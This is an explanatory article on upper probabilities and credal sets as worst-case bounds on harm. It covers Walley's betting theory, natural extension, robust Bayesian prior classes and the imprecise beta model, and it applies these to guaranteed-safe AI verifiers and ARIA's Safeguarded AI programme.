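# Upper probabilities over credal sets as worst-case bounds on harm

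## What an upper probability of harm is

An upper probability is the highest probability that any member of a set of probability distributions gives to an event. The idea comes from the theory of imprecise probability, which statisticians, philosophers and engineers developed for cases where the evidence does not single out one distribution. When the event is a harm, such as a patient's injury or a blackout, the upper probability is a worst-case bound, because the harm can be no more likely than this if the set contains the right distribution. Since 2024, some AI safety researchers have wanted to use such bounds to decide what an AI system may do.

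### Sets of distributions and their two bounds

A probability distribution gives every event a number from 0 to 1. A certain event gets 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person's beliefs amount to one such distribution, which changes as evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a climate forecast to illustrate a problem with requiring such exact numbers. If someone's degree of belief that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75, it is hard to say why it should not be 0.75001 instead.

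The alternative to a single probability distribution is a set of them, called a credal set. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) traces the name to the philosopher Isaac Levi in the 1970s and the mathematical foundation to a 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley. If M is the set and H is the harm, then upper(H) is the largest value of p(H) among the distributions p in M, and lower(H) is the smallest. The difference between them is the width of the set for H. If M has only one member, both equal the ordinary probability of H. If lower(H) is 0 and upper(H) is 1, the bound is vacuous.

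The two bounds are tied together by an identity:

upper(H) = 1 − lower(not H)

Every member of M satisfies p(H) = 1 − p(not H), so the member that gives harm the highest probability also gives safety the lowest. "Harm has a probability of at most 2%" is therefore equivalent to "safety has a probability of at least 98%". But upper(H) and upper(not H) do not usually add up to 1, because different members may give the two maximums.

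### Three models and one action

Suppose a verifier, a procedure that checks an action against a safety requirement, has three world models. A world model is a mathematical description of what follows from a system's actions. For one action, the three models give probabilities of harm of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.02. The requirement is that no action may have more than a 1% probability of harm.

The upper probability is 0.02, so the verifier refuses the action. If it instead averaged the same models with equal weights, it would get 0.0211/3, or about 0.007, which is within the same limit, and it would permit the action.

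Nothing forces the weights to be equal, of course. If the two optimistic models split their share evenly, the average passes 1% once the pessimistic model has a weight of about 0.49. A verifier that averages therefore has to know whether that model's chance of being right is closer to a third or to a half. A verifier that takes the maximum can do without this knowledge, but the pessimistic model then fixes the answer by itself. Strike it from the list and the upper probability falls twentyfold, to 0.001. (Whether averaging is the better policy all the same is a long-running dispute, and a later section takes it up.)

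Credal sets are usually defined as convex, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members. The three separate distributions in the example do not form a convex set, but adding the missing mixtures to form the convex hull does not change the upper probability. A mixture that puts weight w on p and 1 − w on q gives the harm a probability of w·p(H) + (1 − w)·q(H), which lies between p(H) and q(H), so mixing never produces a probability above the largest one already in the set. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (Cozman, 2013) states the general result, which also covers expected values. The hull in the example consists of every possible weighting of the three models, so 0.02 is also the highest average that any choice of weights could produce, and a verifier can report it without choosing weights.

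Convexity is mostly a convenience. According to *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025), when there are finitely many states, linear programming can efficiently find the lowest expected value over a closed convex set, and the lowest expected values of all possible payoffs together determine the set exactly. Taking the convex hull does disturb independence, however. For example, two safety valves might fail independently, each with probability 0.1 under one distribution and 0.9 under another. In an equal mixture of the two distributions, each valve fails with probability 0.5, but both fail together with probability 0.41 rather than the 0.25 that independence would give. As Cozman points out, a convex set can contain distributions with dependence even when all its extreme points have independence. The upper probability that both valves fail is 0.81 with or without the mixtures, so someone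 who wants only that number can ignore the problem.

### Known odds and Knightian uncertainty

Economists distinguish risk, where the outcome is uncertain but the odds are known, from Knightian uncertainty, where the odds are unknown. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight and is often called "ambiguity". A single probability distribution can express risk but not Knightian uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents credal sets as a simple way to represent Knightian uncertainty.

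The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 1961. It holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution can justify both choices by expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires it to be less probable. A credal set in which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 allows both preferences, given a suitable rule for choosing. It is less clear how much this proves about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rival reading by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, on which people suspect that whoever offers the bet has some advantage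 over them. A model with precise probabilities can accommodate that suspicion. Some experiments also find the pattern less common than its fame suggests.

In the urn, blue and yellow each have an upper probability of 2/3, but "blue or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, because every extra blue marble means one fewer yellow marble. Anyone who keeps only the two intervals loses that fact. A verifier that faces several distinct harms can add their upper probabilities to get a valid bound on the chance that at least one of them happens, but the bound may be much too high (here it would be 4/3, which is useless). To get the tight bound, it has to use the full credal set.

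Most real credal sets combine risk with Knightian uncertainty. In the three-model example, the 2% chance of harm under the pessimistic model is risk, and not knowing whether that model is correct is Knightian uncertainty.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed building AI safety around guarantees of this type. They argued that testing finds failures without bounding them. Testers may miss a serious fault, and users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Their proposed approach resembles the certification of aircraft and nuclear plants and has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification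 relative to the world model.

Their formal definition allows for credal sets, because a world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. A model with one precise distribution is the special case where the set has one member. The specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the AI picks its actions) and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result is within a permissible range. If the number is the highest probability of harm and the range is "at most 1%", this is the verifier of the three-model example.

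Human behaviour is the main reason for using sets here. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and open to inspection. They suggest that the world model might instead include a class of possible behaviours for each person, some possibly random, and that the verifier should check the specification against every one. A self-driving car's verifier would need to show that the car is safe enough whether or not pedestrians step off the kerb without looking. It would not need to estimate how often they do this, but safety would be harder to show.

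The proposal also grades verifiers, on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10. Level 9 is a sound bound, which means the true probability of failure is never above the reported figure. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. Many of the lower levels are forms of testing, and at level 6 the verifier produces estimates that would become correct if it ran forever. An upper probability in the full sense requires level 9, and even then the guarantee is relative to the world model.

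### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. He contrasted it with ordinary evaluations, which estimate how often a model misbehaves on a finite list of questions. He wanted a guarantee that, for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, the share of unsafe trajectories stays at or below some percentage. This holds for every member exactly when it holds for the worst one, so Dalrymple was asking for a limit on an upper probability, though he didn't use the term.

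The harm in his sample specification is counterfactual. The specification bounds the probability that the AI injures someone who, under the same resolution of the unknowns, would have been fine had the AI done nothing. If the AI controls a power grid, for example, accidents that would have happened anyway don't count as harm.

Dalrymple also wanted a single mathematical framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. He insisted on including Knightian uncertainty because some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, or even a natural definition of "spread evenly", so one cannot express ignorance by treating all the possibilities as equally likely. The candidate he discussed was a closed convex set of distributions whose total probability may be less than 1, which allows for processes that never finish.

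The rest of the plan was more ambitious. Specialised AI systems would help build the world models and find the proofs, and "gatekeepers" would check autonomous systems in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Success would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. ARIA has since dropped much of this. It stopped the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive by default. ARIA later cancelled the planned second call for cyber-physical applications, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

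Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, records that £18 million moved from machine learning to tooling. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and has redirected the programme towards societal resilience, with cybersecurity first. The framework is still meant to support both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and Ammann's example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists imprecise probability among the theory teams' fields. But the early demonstrations will probably do little to test this part of the theory, since verifying software often means proving that a fault cannot occur at all, given a model of the machine. Power grids and medical devices, where a nonzero upper probability would be useful, come later in Ammann's plan, as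 the tools mature.

### When the bound holds

Suppose that some distribution p* governs what happens. If p* is in M, then p*(H) cannot exceed upper(H), because upper(H) is the maximum over M. This guarantee depends on p* being in M. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) states explicitly that, on the robust Bayesian reading of a credal set, the presence of the true distribution in the set is an assumption.

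The bound holds for a harm whenever some member of M gives that harm at least as high a probability as p* does, even if p* itself is not in M. The set then covers the truth for that harm. Suppose the three models give a second action harm probabilities of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.008. The upper probability is 0.008, so the verifier permits the action. If the true probability is 0.005, the bound holds even though none of the models is right. If it is 0.05, the verifier has permitted an action at five times the limit, even though its calculations were correct. The set has to cover the truth for each harm separately, since its highest probability may be high enough for collisions but far too low for fires.

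Dalrymple and colleagues ask for coverage by requiring the world model to include all relevant future effects and, where feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively. They also suggest an allowance for error in the model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand and a hundred steps, the guaranteed probability drops to about 90%, which is too low to keep harm within a 1% limit. Staying within that limit would require an ε of about one in ten thousand. Someone also has to supply ε, presumably on weaker evidence than went into the model.

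They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, because explicit assumptions can be audited, though an audit will not necessarily reveal a model that was left out. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but people may not be able to inspect a model that works for the AI. They concede this for models of human behaviour.

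All of this assumes that there is a true probability, p*, for the set to contain. Cozman calls this the "sensitivity analysis" interpretation and distinguishes it from one in which the set itself represents uncertainty and no distribution in it is the correct one. Walley also took this distinction seriously. If there is no p*, the upper probability cannot be right or wrong by comparison with it, so its meaning has to come from what it commits its holder to do, starting with the prices at which they would bet.

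## Upper probability as a betting commitment

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, he in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a ticket at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961 and let the buying and selling prices differ. P.M. Williams developed the idea in a 1975 paper, published only in 2007, and Peter Walley built a full theory on it in his 1991 book. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes Walley's theory as essentially Williams's with one more axiom, for "conglomerability", which matters only when there are infinitely many cases to condition on.

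### A buying price and a selling price

A gamble is an uncertain reward, measured in utility, that depends on how the world turns out. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, attaches two prices to each gamble. The lower prevision is the highest price below which a person would always buy the gamble, and the upper prevision is the lowest price above which they would always sell it. The model leaves open what they do at exactly those prices. When the gamble is a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens, the two prices are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

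The betting commitment falls on whoever vouches for a verifier's reports, such as a safety agency, because the verifier is a procedure and makes no bets. In the three-model example, the lower probability of harm was 0.0001 and the upper probability was 0.02. An agency that reports these numbers must be willing to insure people against the harm at any premium above 2% of the sum insured, so it should accept 21 for 1,000 units of cover. It should also be willing to buy 1,000 units of cover at any price below 0.1. At prices from 0.1 to 20, the agency has no commitment either way, and Walley thinks that either trading or declining may be reasonable. De Finetti's single price for buying and selling leaves no such gap, and Walley calls the insistence on one price the "Bayesian dogma of precision".

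This explains why a vacuous bound is worthless. An agency that reports an upper probability of 1 has promised to sell cover only for more than the cover could ever pay out, which anybody would do. The lower the reported number, the more offers the agency has to accept and the more it stands to lose if it is wrong. (Whether an agency should have to sell such cover in practice, as an audit, is a question for a later section.)

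The two prices need not be the sharpest ones the agency could give. Walley compares such prices to dating Aristotle's life between 400 and 300 BC, which is correct but rough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Walley thought most models capture only some of a person's dispositions to bet. An agency that reports an upper probability of 0.02 might therefore also be willing to sell at 0.015 without contradicting itself.

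### Sure loss and coherence

Some lists of prices are plainly mistaken because they guarantee that the agency loses money, which Walley calls a sure loss. Suppose one department of the agency reports an upper probability of harm of 0.02, while another, working separately, reports a lower probability of 0.05. A customer can buy a ticket from the agency for just over 0.02 and sell it back for just under 0.05. The agency loses about 0.03 whether or not the harm happens, because it has its own ticket back.

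The general condition, as *Improved Methods for Checking Avoiding Sure Loss* states it, is that for any gambles f₁, …, fₙ with stated buying prices and any non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ,

max over all states ω of Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(ω) − lower(fᵢ)] ≥ 0

In words, no combination of purchases at the stated prices may lose in every state. The condition also covers sales, because selling a ticket for 0.02 is the same as buying, for −0.02, the obligation to pay out on it.

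A sure loss can be harder to spot when the tickets differ. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives the example of Jack, a game-show contestant who will draw a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. Jack would pay 5,000 for the first and 5,500 for the second. Neither price is unreasonable by itself, but if he buys both, he pays 10,500 euros for prizes that together return at most 10,000.

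Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that betting commitments lead to a sure loss exactly when the credal set is empty. The agency's set is empty because no probability can be both at least 0.05 and at most 0.02.

Coherence requires not only that a person avoid sure loss, but also that each price take account of what their other prices imply. For example, the agency might sell cover against a collision at 0.01 and against a fire at 0.02, but cover against "collision or fire" only at 0.05. Nobody can make a certain profit from these prices. But a customer who wants the combined cover can buy the two separate policies for 0.03, and they pay at least as much in every case. The agency is therefore already committed to selling the combined cover at 0.03, which makes its price of 0.05 incoherent. The mistake doesn't lose the agency money,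 but if the limit on harm were 4%, a verifier using 0.05 would refuse an action that is within the limit according to the agency's other prices.

If a person has prices for all gambles, coherence comes down to three axioms:

lower(X) ≥ the smallest value X can take

lower(λX) = λ · lower(X), for any λ > 0

lower(X + Y) ≥ lower(X) + lower(Y)

A person should pay at least what a gamble is certain to return, should scale the price in proportion to the payoffs, and should pay at least as much for a bundle of gambles as for all its parts bought separately. The envelope theorem shows that prices are coherent in this sense exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability distributions. Anyone with coherent prices can therefore calculate as though they had a credal set, even if they never thought of any distribution as the true one.

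The theory assigns prices to gambles of every kind, not just to events, because event probabilities can lose information. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, illustrates this with a football match. Someone judges that the home team's chance of winning is no better than even, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The probability of a win then lies between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. A bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lower prevision of 0, because a win is at least as probable as a draw. The three intervals alone would also allow a win probability of 1/3 with a draw probability of 1/2, which reduces the lower prevision to −1/6.

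Safety evidence is often comparative. For example, "the monitor misses at most 10% of faults" compares missed faults with all faults but doesn't give the probability of either.

### Deriving a bound from a fault rate and a miss rate

Natural extension finds the tightest bounds on a new event that follow from the bounds already stated. Take a system with a monitor, and suppose the agency accepts a fault statement (the probability of a fault is at most 0.02) and a monitor statement (the monitor misses at most 10% of faults). Harm is a missed fault. There are three possible states: no fault, a fault that the monitor catches, and a fault that it misses. Call their probabilities n, c and m. The upper probability of harm is the solution to this problem:

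maximise m, subject to

c + m ≤ 0.02

m ≤ 0.1(c + m)

n + c + m = 1, with n, c and m all at least 0

This is a linear program, because the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. The solution is n = 0.98, c = 0.018 and m = 0.002, so the upper probability of harm is 0.002. Without the monitor statement, every fault might be missed, so the maximum rises to 0.02.

A reader who distrusts the software might wonder whether it overlooked a distribution with a higher m. The dual solution settles this with two weights, 0.1 for the fault statement and 1 for the monitor statement. Multiply each inequality by its weight, after moving the unknowns in the monitor statement to the left:

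0.1c + 0.1m ≤ 0.002

−0.1c + 0.9m ≤ 0

Adding the two inequalities gives m ≤ 0.002. Every distribution that satisfies both inequalities also satisfies their sum, so none can give harm a probability above 0.002. The weights are therefore a certificate of this bound, which anyone can check by adding the two inequalities, without knowing how the weights were found. There is a solution with m = 0.002, so no smaller upper bound is valid.

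Finding the weights, y₁ for the fault statement and y₂ for the monitor statement, is a linear program as well. It minimizes the bound 0.02y₁ while requiring the weighted sum to cover a ticket on harm in every state. A caught fault requires y₁ − 0.1y₂ ≥ 0, and a missed fault requires y₁ + 0.9y₂ ≥ 1. The first condition limits y₂ to at most 10y₁, so the second requires y₁ to be at least 0.1.

The same weights describe two trades that the agency has already agreed to, if we ignore the small amount above each price that it could demand.

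| The agency's trade | No fault | Fault caught | Fault missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a tenth of a ticket on "fault" for 0.002 | +0.002 | −0.098 | −0.098 |
| Sells a ticket on "missed" for 0.1, called off if there is no fault | 0 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Total | +0.002 | +0.002 | −0.998 |

The total equals what the agency would get from selling one ticket on harm for 0.002. If the agency stands by both statements, it has to insure against harm at any premium above 0.002, even if it never considered that price.

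Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, treat every conditional statement as a called-off bet of this kind. They trace the problem of deriving new probabilities from stated ones to George Boole, who recognised in 1854 that the stated probabilities usually determine only bounds on the new ones. This is true even if the stated probabilities are exact. In one example, someone gives precise probabilities to all 27 possible sets of results in a three-team tournament. The probability that a particular team wins can still be anything from 0.325 to 0.53, because goals scored decide ties.

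Most earlier methods searched over unknown probabilities, like the program for m above. Walley and colleagues instead take the dual approach and work directly with weighted sums of the statements, partly because the usual programs can go wrong when a conditioning event might have probability zero. If faults have probability zero, the inequality m ≤ 0.1(c + m) becomes 0 ≤ 0 and places no restriction on the monitor. This does not affect the bound on harm, since without faults there are no missed faults. But when the statements allow an event to have probability zero, it can make an answer about what to expect after that event unreliable.

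The certificate covers only the step from the two statements to the bound. If engineers tested the monitor on faults that were easier to detect than real ones, and it really misses 30%, the bound should be 0.006. The wording of the evidence matters even more. "The monitor is out of order at most 10% of the time" sounds similar, but all the faults might occur during those periods, and then the upper probability of harm is 0.02 again. (Problems with thousands of statements also raise the question of whether the computer's answer is sound, which has its own section below.)

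### What remains of the Dutch-book argument

De Finetti's case for probability rests on the claim that rational people avoid Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Bradley observes in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* that real bookmakers offer odds that break the probability axioms and don't go bankrupt, because they charge enough on each side to profit whatever happens. De Finetti's argument therefore has to assume people who set prices purely by their beliefs and aim to break even. Bradley compares them to a cooperative insurer that wants to charge the lowest premiums that will cover its expected losses.

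Bradley also rejects Complementarity, which requires a person to find at least one side of any bet acceptable, because somebody with little evidence may reasonably want neither. Smith raised the same objection, which counts against de Finetti's single price but not against Walley's two prices. Bradley can still use weaker conditions, such as the condition that bets acceptable one by one are acceptable as a package, to show that a person's buying price for a ticket should never exceed their selling price. He can also show that the buying prices for two incompatible events should never add up to more than the buying price for "one or the other".

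He then adds a further principle to derive belief functions, a special class of lower probabilities, but this principle seems too strong. In an example from Walley, someone tosses a fair coin and then tosses it again in a way that may depend on the first result. Each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads. The lower probability of at least one head is 1/2, because the second result might always copy the first, and the lower probability of two heads is 0, because the second result might always be the opposite. For a belief function, these two numbers would have to add up to at least 1. Yet the prices are coherent and don't look irrational.

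Bradley's other concern is that betting prices are consequences of beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. This matters less to a safety agency than to a philosopher who wants to know what a belief is, because the public can hold the agency to its prices whatever its staff privately believe.

### Bets on a catastrophe

The axioms about scaling and bundling assume that gambles pay in units of utility. Walley says they would be unreasonable for money, since a bet that is acceptable in dollars may not be acceptable in thousands of dollars. An insurer that covers one house on a flood plain may refuse to cover all of them at the same rate, because one flood would ruin it. Miranda notes that money is an adequate substitute for utility only when the stakes are small compared with the person's capital. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) extends the theory to gambles that pay in currency, and contrasts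 this with the older approach of Anscombe and Aumann, which pays rewards indirectly through lotteries.

Neither approach gives a buyer any reason to bet on a global catastrophe. Bradley points out that the betting argument also needs the prize to be worth the same however the world turns out. An umbrella is a poor prize for a bet on the weather, since people value it more if it rains. Money is a much worse prize for a bet on the end of civilisation, because the winner would probably be dead, the seller could not pay, and there would be nothing to buy. Nobody would pay anything for such a ticket, so the agency could offer it at one in a billion without losing money, which means the threat of a loss is weakest for the most severe harms.

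After a smaller disaster, such as a long blackout, the winners could collect, but only until the seller's money ran out. An agency with 10 million in capital might sell 1 billion in cover against an event whose true probability is 5%. It could pay out only about 10 million, so its expected payout is about half a million. A premium of 0.1% would bring in 1 million, so the agency would profit on average.

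Who buys also matters. Some customers would only want protection, but others might know more than the agency or be able to cause the harm themselves. Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute people's choices in Ellsberg's urn to this kind of suspicion. An agency could believe its bound of 0.02 and still be foolish to sell to such customers at 0.021. The commitment makes sense only towards a customer who has no private information and no influence over the outcome.

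Walley concedes that buying and selling gambles is "somewhat artificial", but says that the same numbers also matter for other decisions. In his theory, a person prefers one option to another when the lower prevision of the first minus the second is above zero (his rule of maximality, covered in a later section, builds on this). Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent the harm, and its cost is measured as a fraction of the harm's severity. The agency should install it if the cost is below the lower probability of harm and go without it if the cost is above the upper probability. If those probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.02, the agency must pay for any safeguard that costs less than 0.01% of the harm and turn down any that costs more than 2%.

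This is a better way to understand an upper probability of catastrophe, because nobody has to take the other side of a bet or collect on it. An agency that reports one in a billion has to defend rejecting almost every proposed safeguard. This interpretation does require putting the cost of a safeguard and the badness of a catastrophe on one scale, which is hard, but the agency has to do that whenever it decides how much to spend on safety.

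### Prices and candidate truths

The sensitivity-analysis reading treats the credal set as a list of candidates for an unknown true distribution. Walley accepts this reading only where there really is an unknown probability. He thinks that in most problems the "underlying" precise probability has no useful meaning, and that the theory can do without it because buying and selling prices justify all the rules. Miranda accepts the reading more broadly, as an alternative representation that leads to the same unconditional bounds. The bound for the fault-and-monitor program, for instance, is 0.002 on either reading.

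The two readings can give different numbers when someone assumes independence. Walley calls two events independent if learning about one would not change the person's prices for the other, while the sensitivity-analysis reading requires them to be independent under every candidate distribution. An agency that relies on two safeguards failing independently therefore has to specify which definition it is using. Walley complained in 1996 that all previous work in AI had taken the sensitivity-analysis definition for granted. The guaranteed-safe AI proposal also fits the sensitivity-analysis reading, since its sound bounds are upper limits on the true probability of failure.

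For safety, the main weakness of the betting reading is that an agency can be coherent and badly wrong. Miranda distinguishes internal rationality, which is consistency among a person's own judgements, from external rationality, which is consistency with the evidence. Coherence guarantees only internal rationality. Suppose the agency quotes an upper probability of 0.0001 for a harm that happens once in a hundred times. If its other prices are consistent with this one, no customer can make it lose for certain, but if it sells 10,000 tickets at that price, it will take in 1 and pay out about 100. The agency's starting numbers, like the 0.02 for faults, have to come from evidence, or from a judgement about which prior probabilities are reasonable when there is little evidence.

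## Classes of priors and harms never yet observed

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, the probability distribution someone holds before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to produce a posterior. When a harm has never happened, the data contain little information about it, so the posterior depends mostly on the prior. Robust Bayesian statisticians acknowledge that their best prior may be wrong, so they repeat the analysis for a class of priors around it, which is a credal set. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

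A class of priors built around one estimate suits engineers who have a figure such as "one in a million" but some doubt about it. A prior can be wrong in different ways, and the upper probability can change a hundredfold depending on which kinds of error the class allows for.

### Contaminating the best prior

The standard class is the ε-contamination class. The analyst has a best prior, P0, but thinks a share ε of it may be wrong. The class contains every distribution of the form (1 − ε)P0 + εQ, where Q can be any distribution. In effect, P0 is right with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε a distribution the analyst knows nothing about replaces it.

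A member of the class gives the harm H a probability of (1 − ε)P0(H) + εQ(H). Only Q(H) varies, and it is largest when Q makes the harm certain, so

upper(H) = (1 − ε)P0(H) + ε

The upper probability is therefore never below ε. If the engineers' figure is one in a million and ε is 0.01, the upper probability is about 0.01, ten thousand times their figure. A redesign that makes the harm a thousand times rarer under P0 leaves the bound at about 0.01. To get a bound near one in a million, the agency would have to put the chance of a serious modelling error below one in a million.

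A good argument for this floor is that if the model has a 1% chance of being worthless, and a worthless model gives no information about the harm, then nothing rules out a 1% chance of harm. The argument against it is that disaster is rarely certain just because the model is wrong. A bridge designed for the wrong wind load, for example, is probably not sure to collapse. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* describes ways to shrink the class by restricting Q, for example to distributions with a single peak. For one harm, the simplest restriction is a cap on Q(H). If the cap is 0.001, the upper probability in the example falls to about 0.000011. But someone then has to defend the cap, which is a claim about how likely the harm could be if the model is wrong.

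### Bounding the odds instead

Another class assumes that P0 is wrong by at most some factor. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the class contains the distributions that multiply or divide the odds P0 gives to any event by at most k. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) counts a class of this kind, the density ratio class, among the most common models in robust statistics. Multiplying the odds of H by k and converting back to a probability gives

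upper(H) = k·P0(H) / [1 − P0(H) + k·P0(H)]

If P0(H) is one in a million and k is 100, the upper probability is about 0.0001. It shrinks in proportion to the engineers' figure, so it can be tiny.

| Class around P0 | If P0(H) = 0.000001 | If P0(H) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.01 | about 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No event's probability changes by more than 0.01 | about 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Odds change by a factor of at most 100 | about 0.0001 | 0 |

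As the last column shows, the odds-bounded class allows for engineers misjudging a known danger but not for their overlooking one. If they left a harm out of their model, its probability under P0 is 0, and multiplying its odds by any factor leaves it at 0. An agency that worries about both errors could contaminate the odds-bounded class, but then the bound again cannot fall below ε. The agency can get a tiny bound only if it is willing to say that an overlooked harm is about as improbable as that bound, or that the overlooked part of the world is mostly harmless.

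### What the data do to the class

So far the contamination has applied directly to the harm. It can also apply to a prior over the system's unknown harm rate, and evidence can then reduce the contamination. Let C be a set of harm rates, such as "at least one in a thousand", and let x be the data. The marginal likelihood m0 is the probability that P0 gave to x in advance, averaged over all harm rates, and L is the highest probability that any single rate in C gives to x.

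The worst Q wastes no weight outside C, because weight there can only lower the posterior probability of C. Inside C, it puts everything on the rate that fits the data best. This gives

upper(C|x) = [(1 − ε)m0·P0(C|x) + ε·L] / [(1 − ε)m0 + ε·L]

In 1973, Peter Huber proved an equivalent result, which *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data* (2015) restates. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (1986), Berger and Berliner studied the range of posterior probabilities over the same class.

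Suppose the engineers are sure that the harm rate is one in a million per run, and the agency contaminates their prior with ε = 0.01. Before any testing, the upper probability that the rate is at least one in a thousand is 0.01. Then the system completes 5,000 runs without harm. This record has probability 0.0067 if the rate is one in a thousand and 0.995 if the engineers are right, so the upper probability falls to about 0.00007. If one of the 5,000 runs had caused harm, the upper probability would have risen to about 0.064, because even one harm is very unlikely at the engineers' rate. The engineers' prior would still have given 0, because it assigns probability 0 to every other rate.

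The odds-bounded class responds differently to data if it limits the ratio between the prior weights of any two harm rates. Bayes' rule multiplies each rate's weight by the same likelihood under every prior, so if a member's ratio differs from P0's by a factor of at most k before the data, it differs by the same factor afterwards, even after a million clean runs or a disaster.

A common objection to the contamination class is that the worst Q is chosen to fit the data after they are seen. This matters little in the example, because there is one unknown rate and each run either causes harm or does not. With richer data, a Q chosen in hindsight may fit so much better than P0 that L is enormous compared with m0, which puts the upper probability of C close to 1. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, suggest that learning and robustness conflict to some degree.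 In their example, a strong constraint on the probability of the data keeps the answers stable but prevents learning, while relaxing it allows learning but makes the answers brittle.

### Starting without a best prior

For a new kind of system, there may be no base prior P0 suitable for building a contamination class. Walley (1996) proposed a method for this case in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, using a bag of marbles with initially unknown contents as his standard problem. When the only outcomes are harm and no harm, the method is called the imprecise beta model.

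A beta distribution is a convenient prior for an unknown rate because it works like a record of imaginary earlier trials. If there were s imaginary trials and a share t of them caused harm, then after k harms in n real trials the probability of harm on the next trial is (k + st)/(n + s). An ordinary Bayesian has to choose t. Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so the probability runs

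from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s)

The interval is vacuous before any trials and narrows toward the observed frequency as n grows. The imprecise Dirichlet model extends this to any number of outcomes. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) gives one of Walley's examples, in which the first six marbles are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8.

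These bounds stay the same if someone decides to distinguish light blue from dark blue. A uniform prior, by contrast, gives red a probability of 2/8 if the outcomes are "red" and "not red", but 2/9 if they are red, blue and green. An agency that used uniform priors could therefore change its estimate of harm by dividing accidents into more types. *Learning from multinomial data*, by Coolen and Augustin, goes further with an alternative that makes no assumption about how many categories there are.

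The model can also be written as a contamination class, as *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) points out. If P0(H) is the observed frequency k/n and ε is s/(n + s), the contamination formula gives exactly (k + s)/(n + s). The floor remains but falls as the record gets longer, so a long clean record can produce a very small bound.

### A million clean runs

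Suppose an AI system has completed a million runs without causing harm. With s = 2, the upper probability of harm on the next run is 2/1,000,002, or about two in a million. But if the system is about to do another million runs, the agency needs the upper probability of at least one harm among them.

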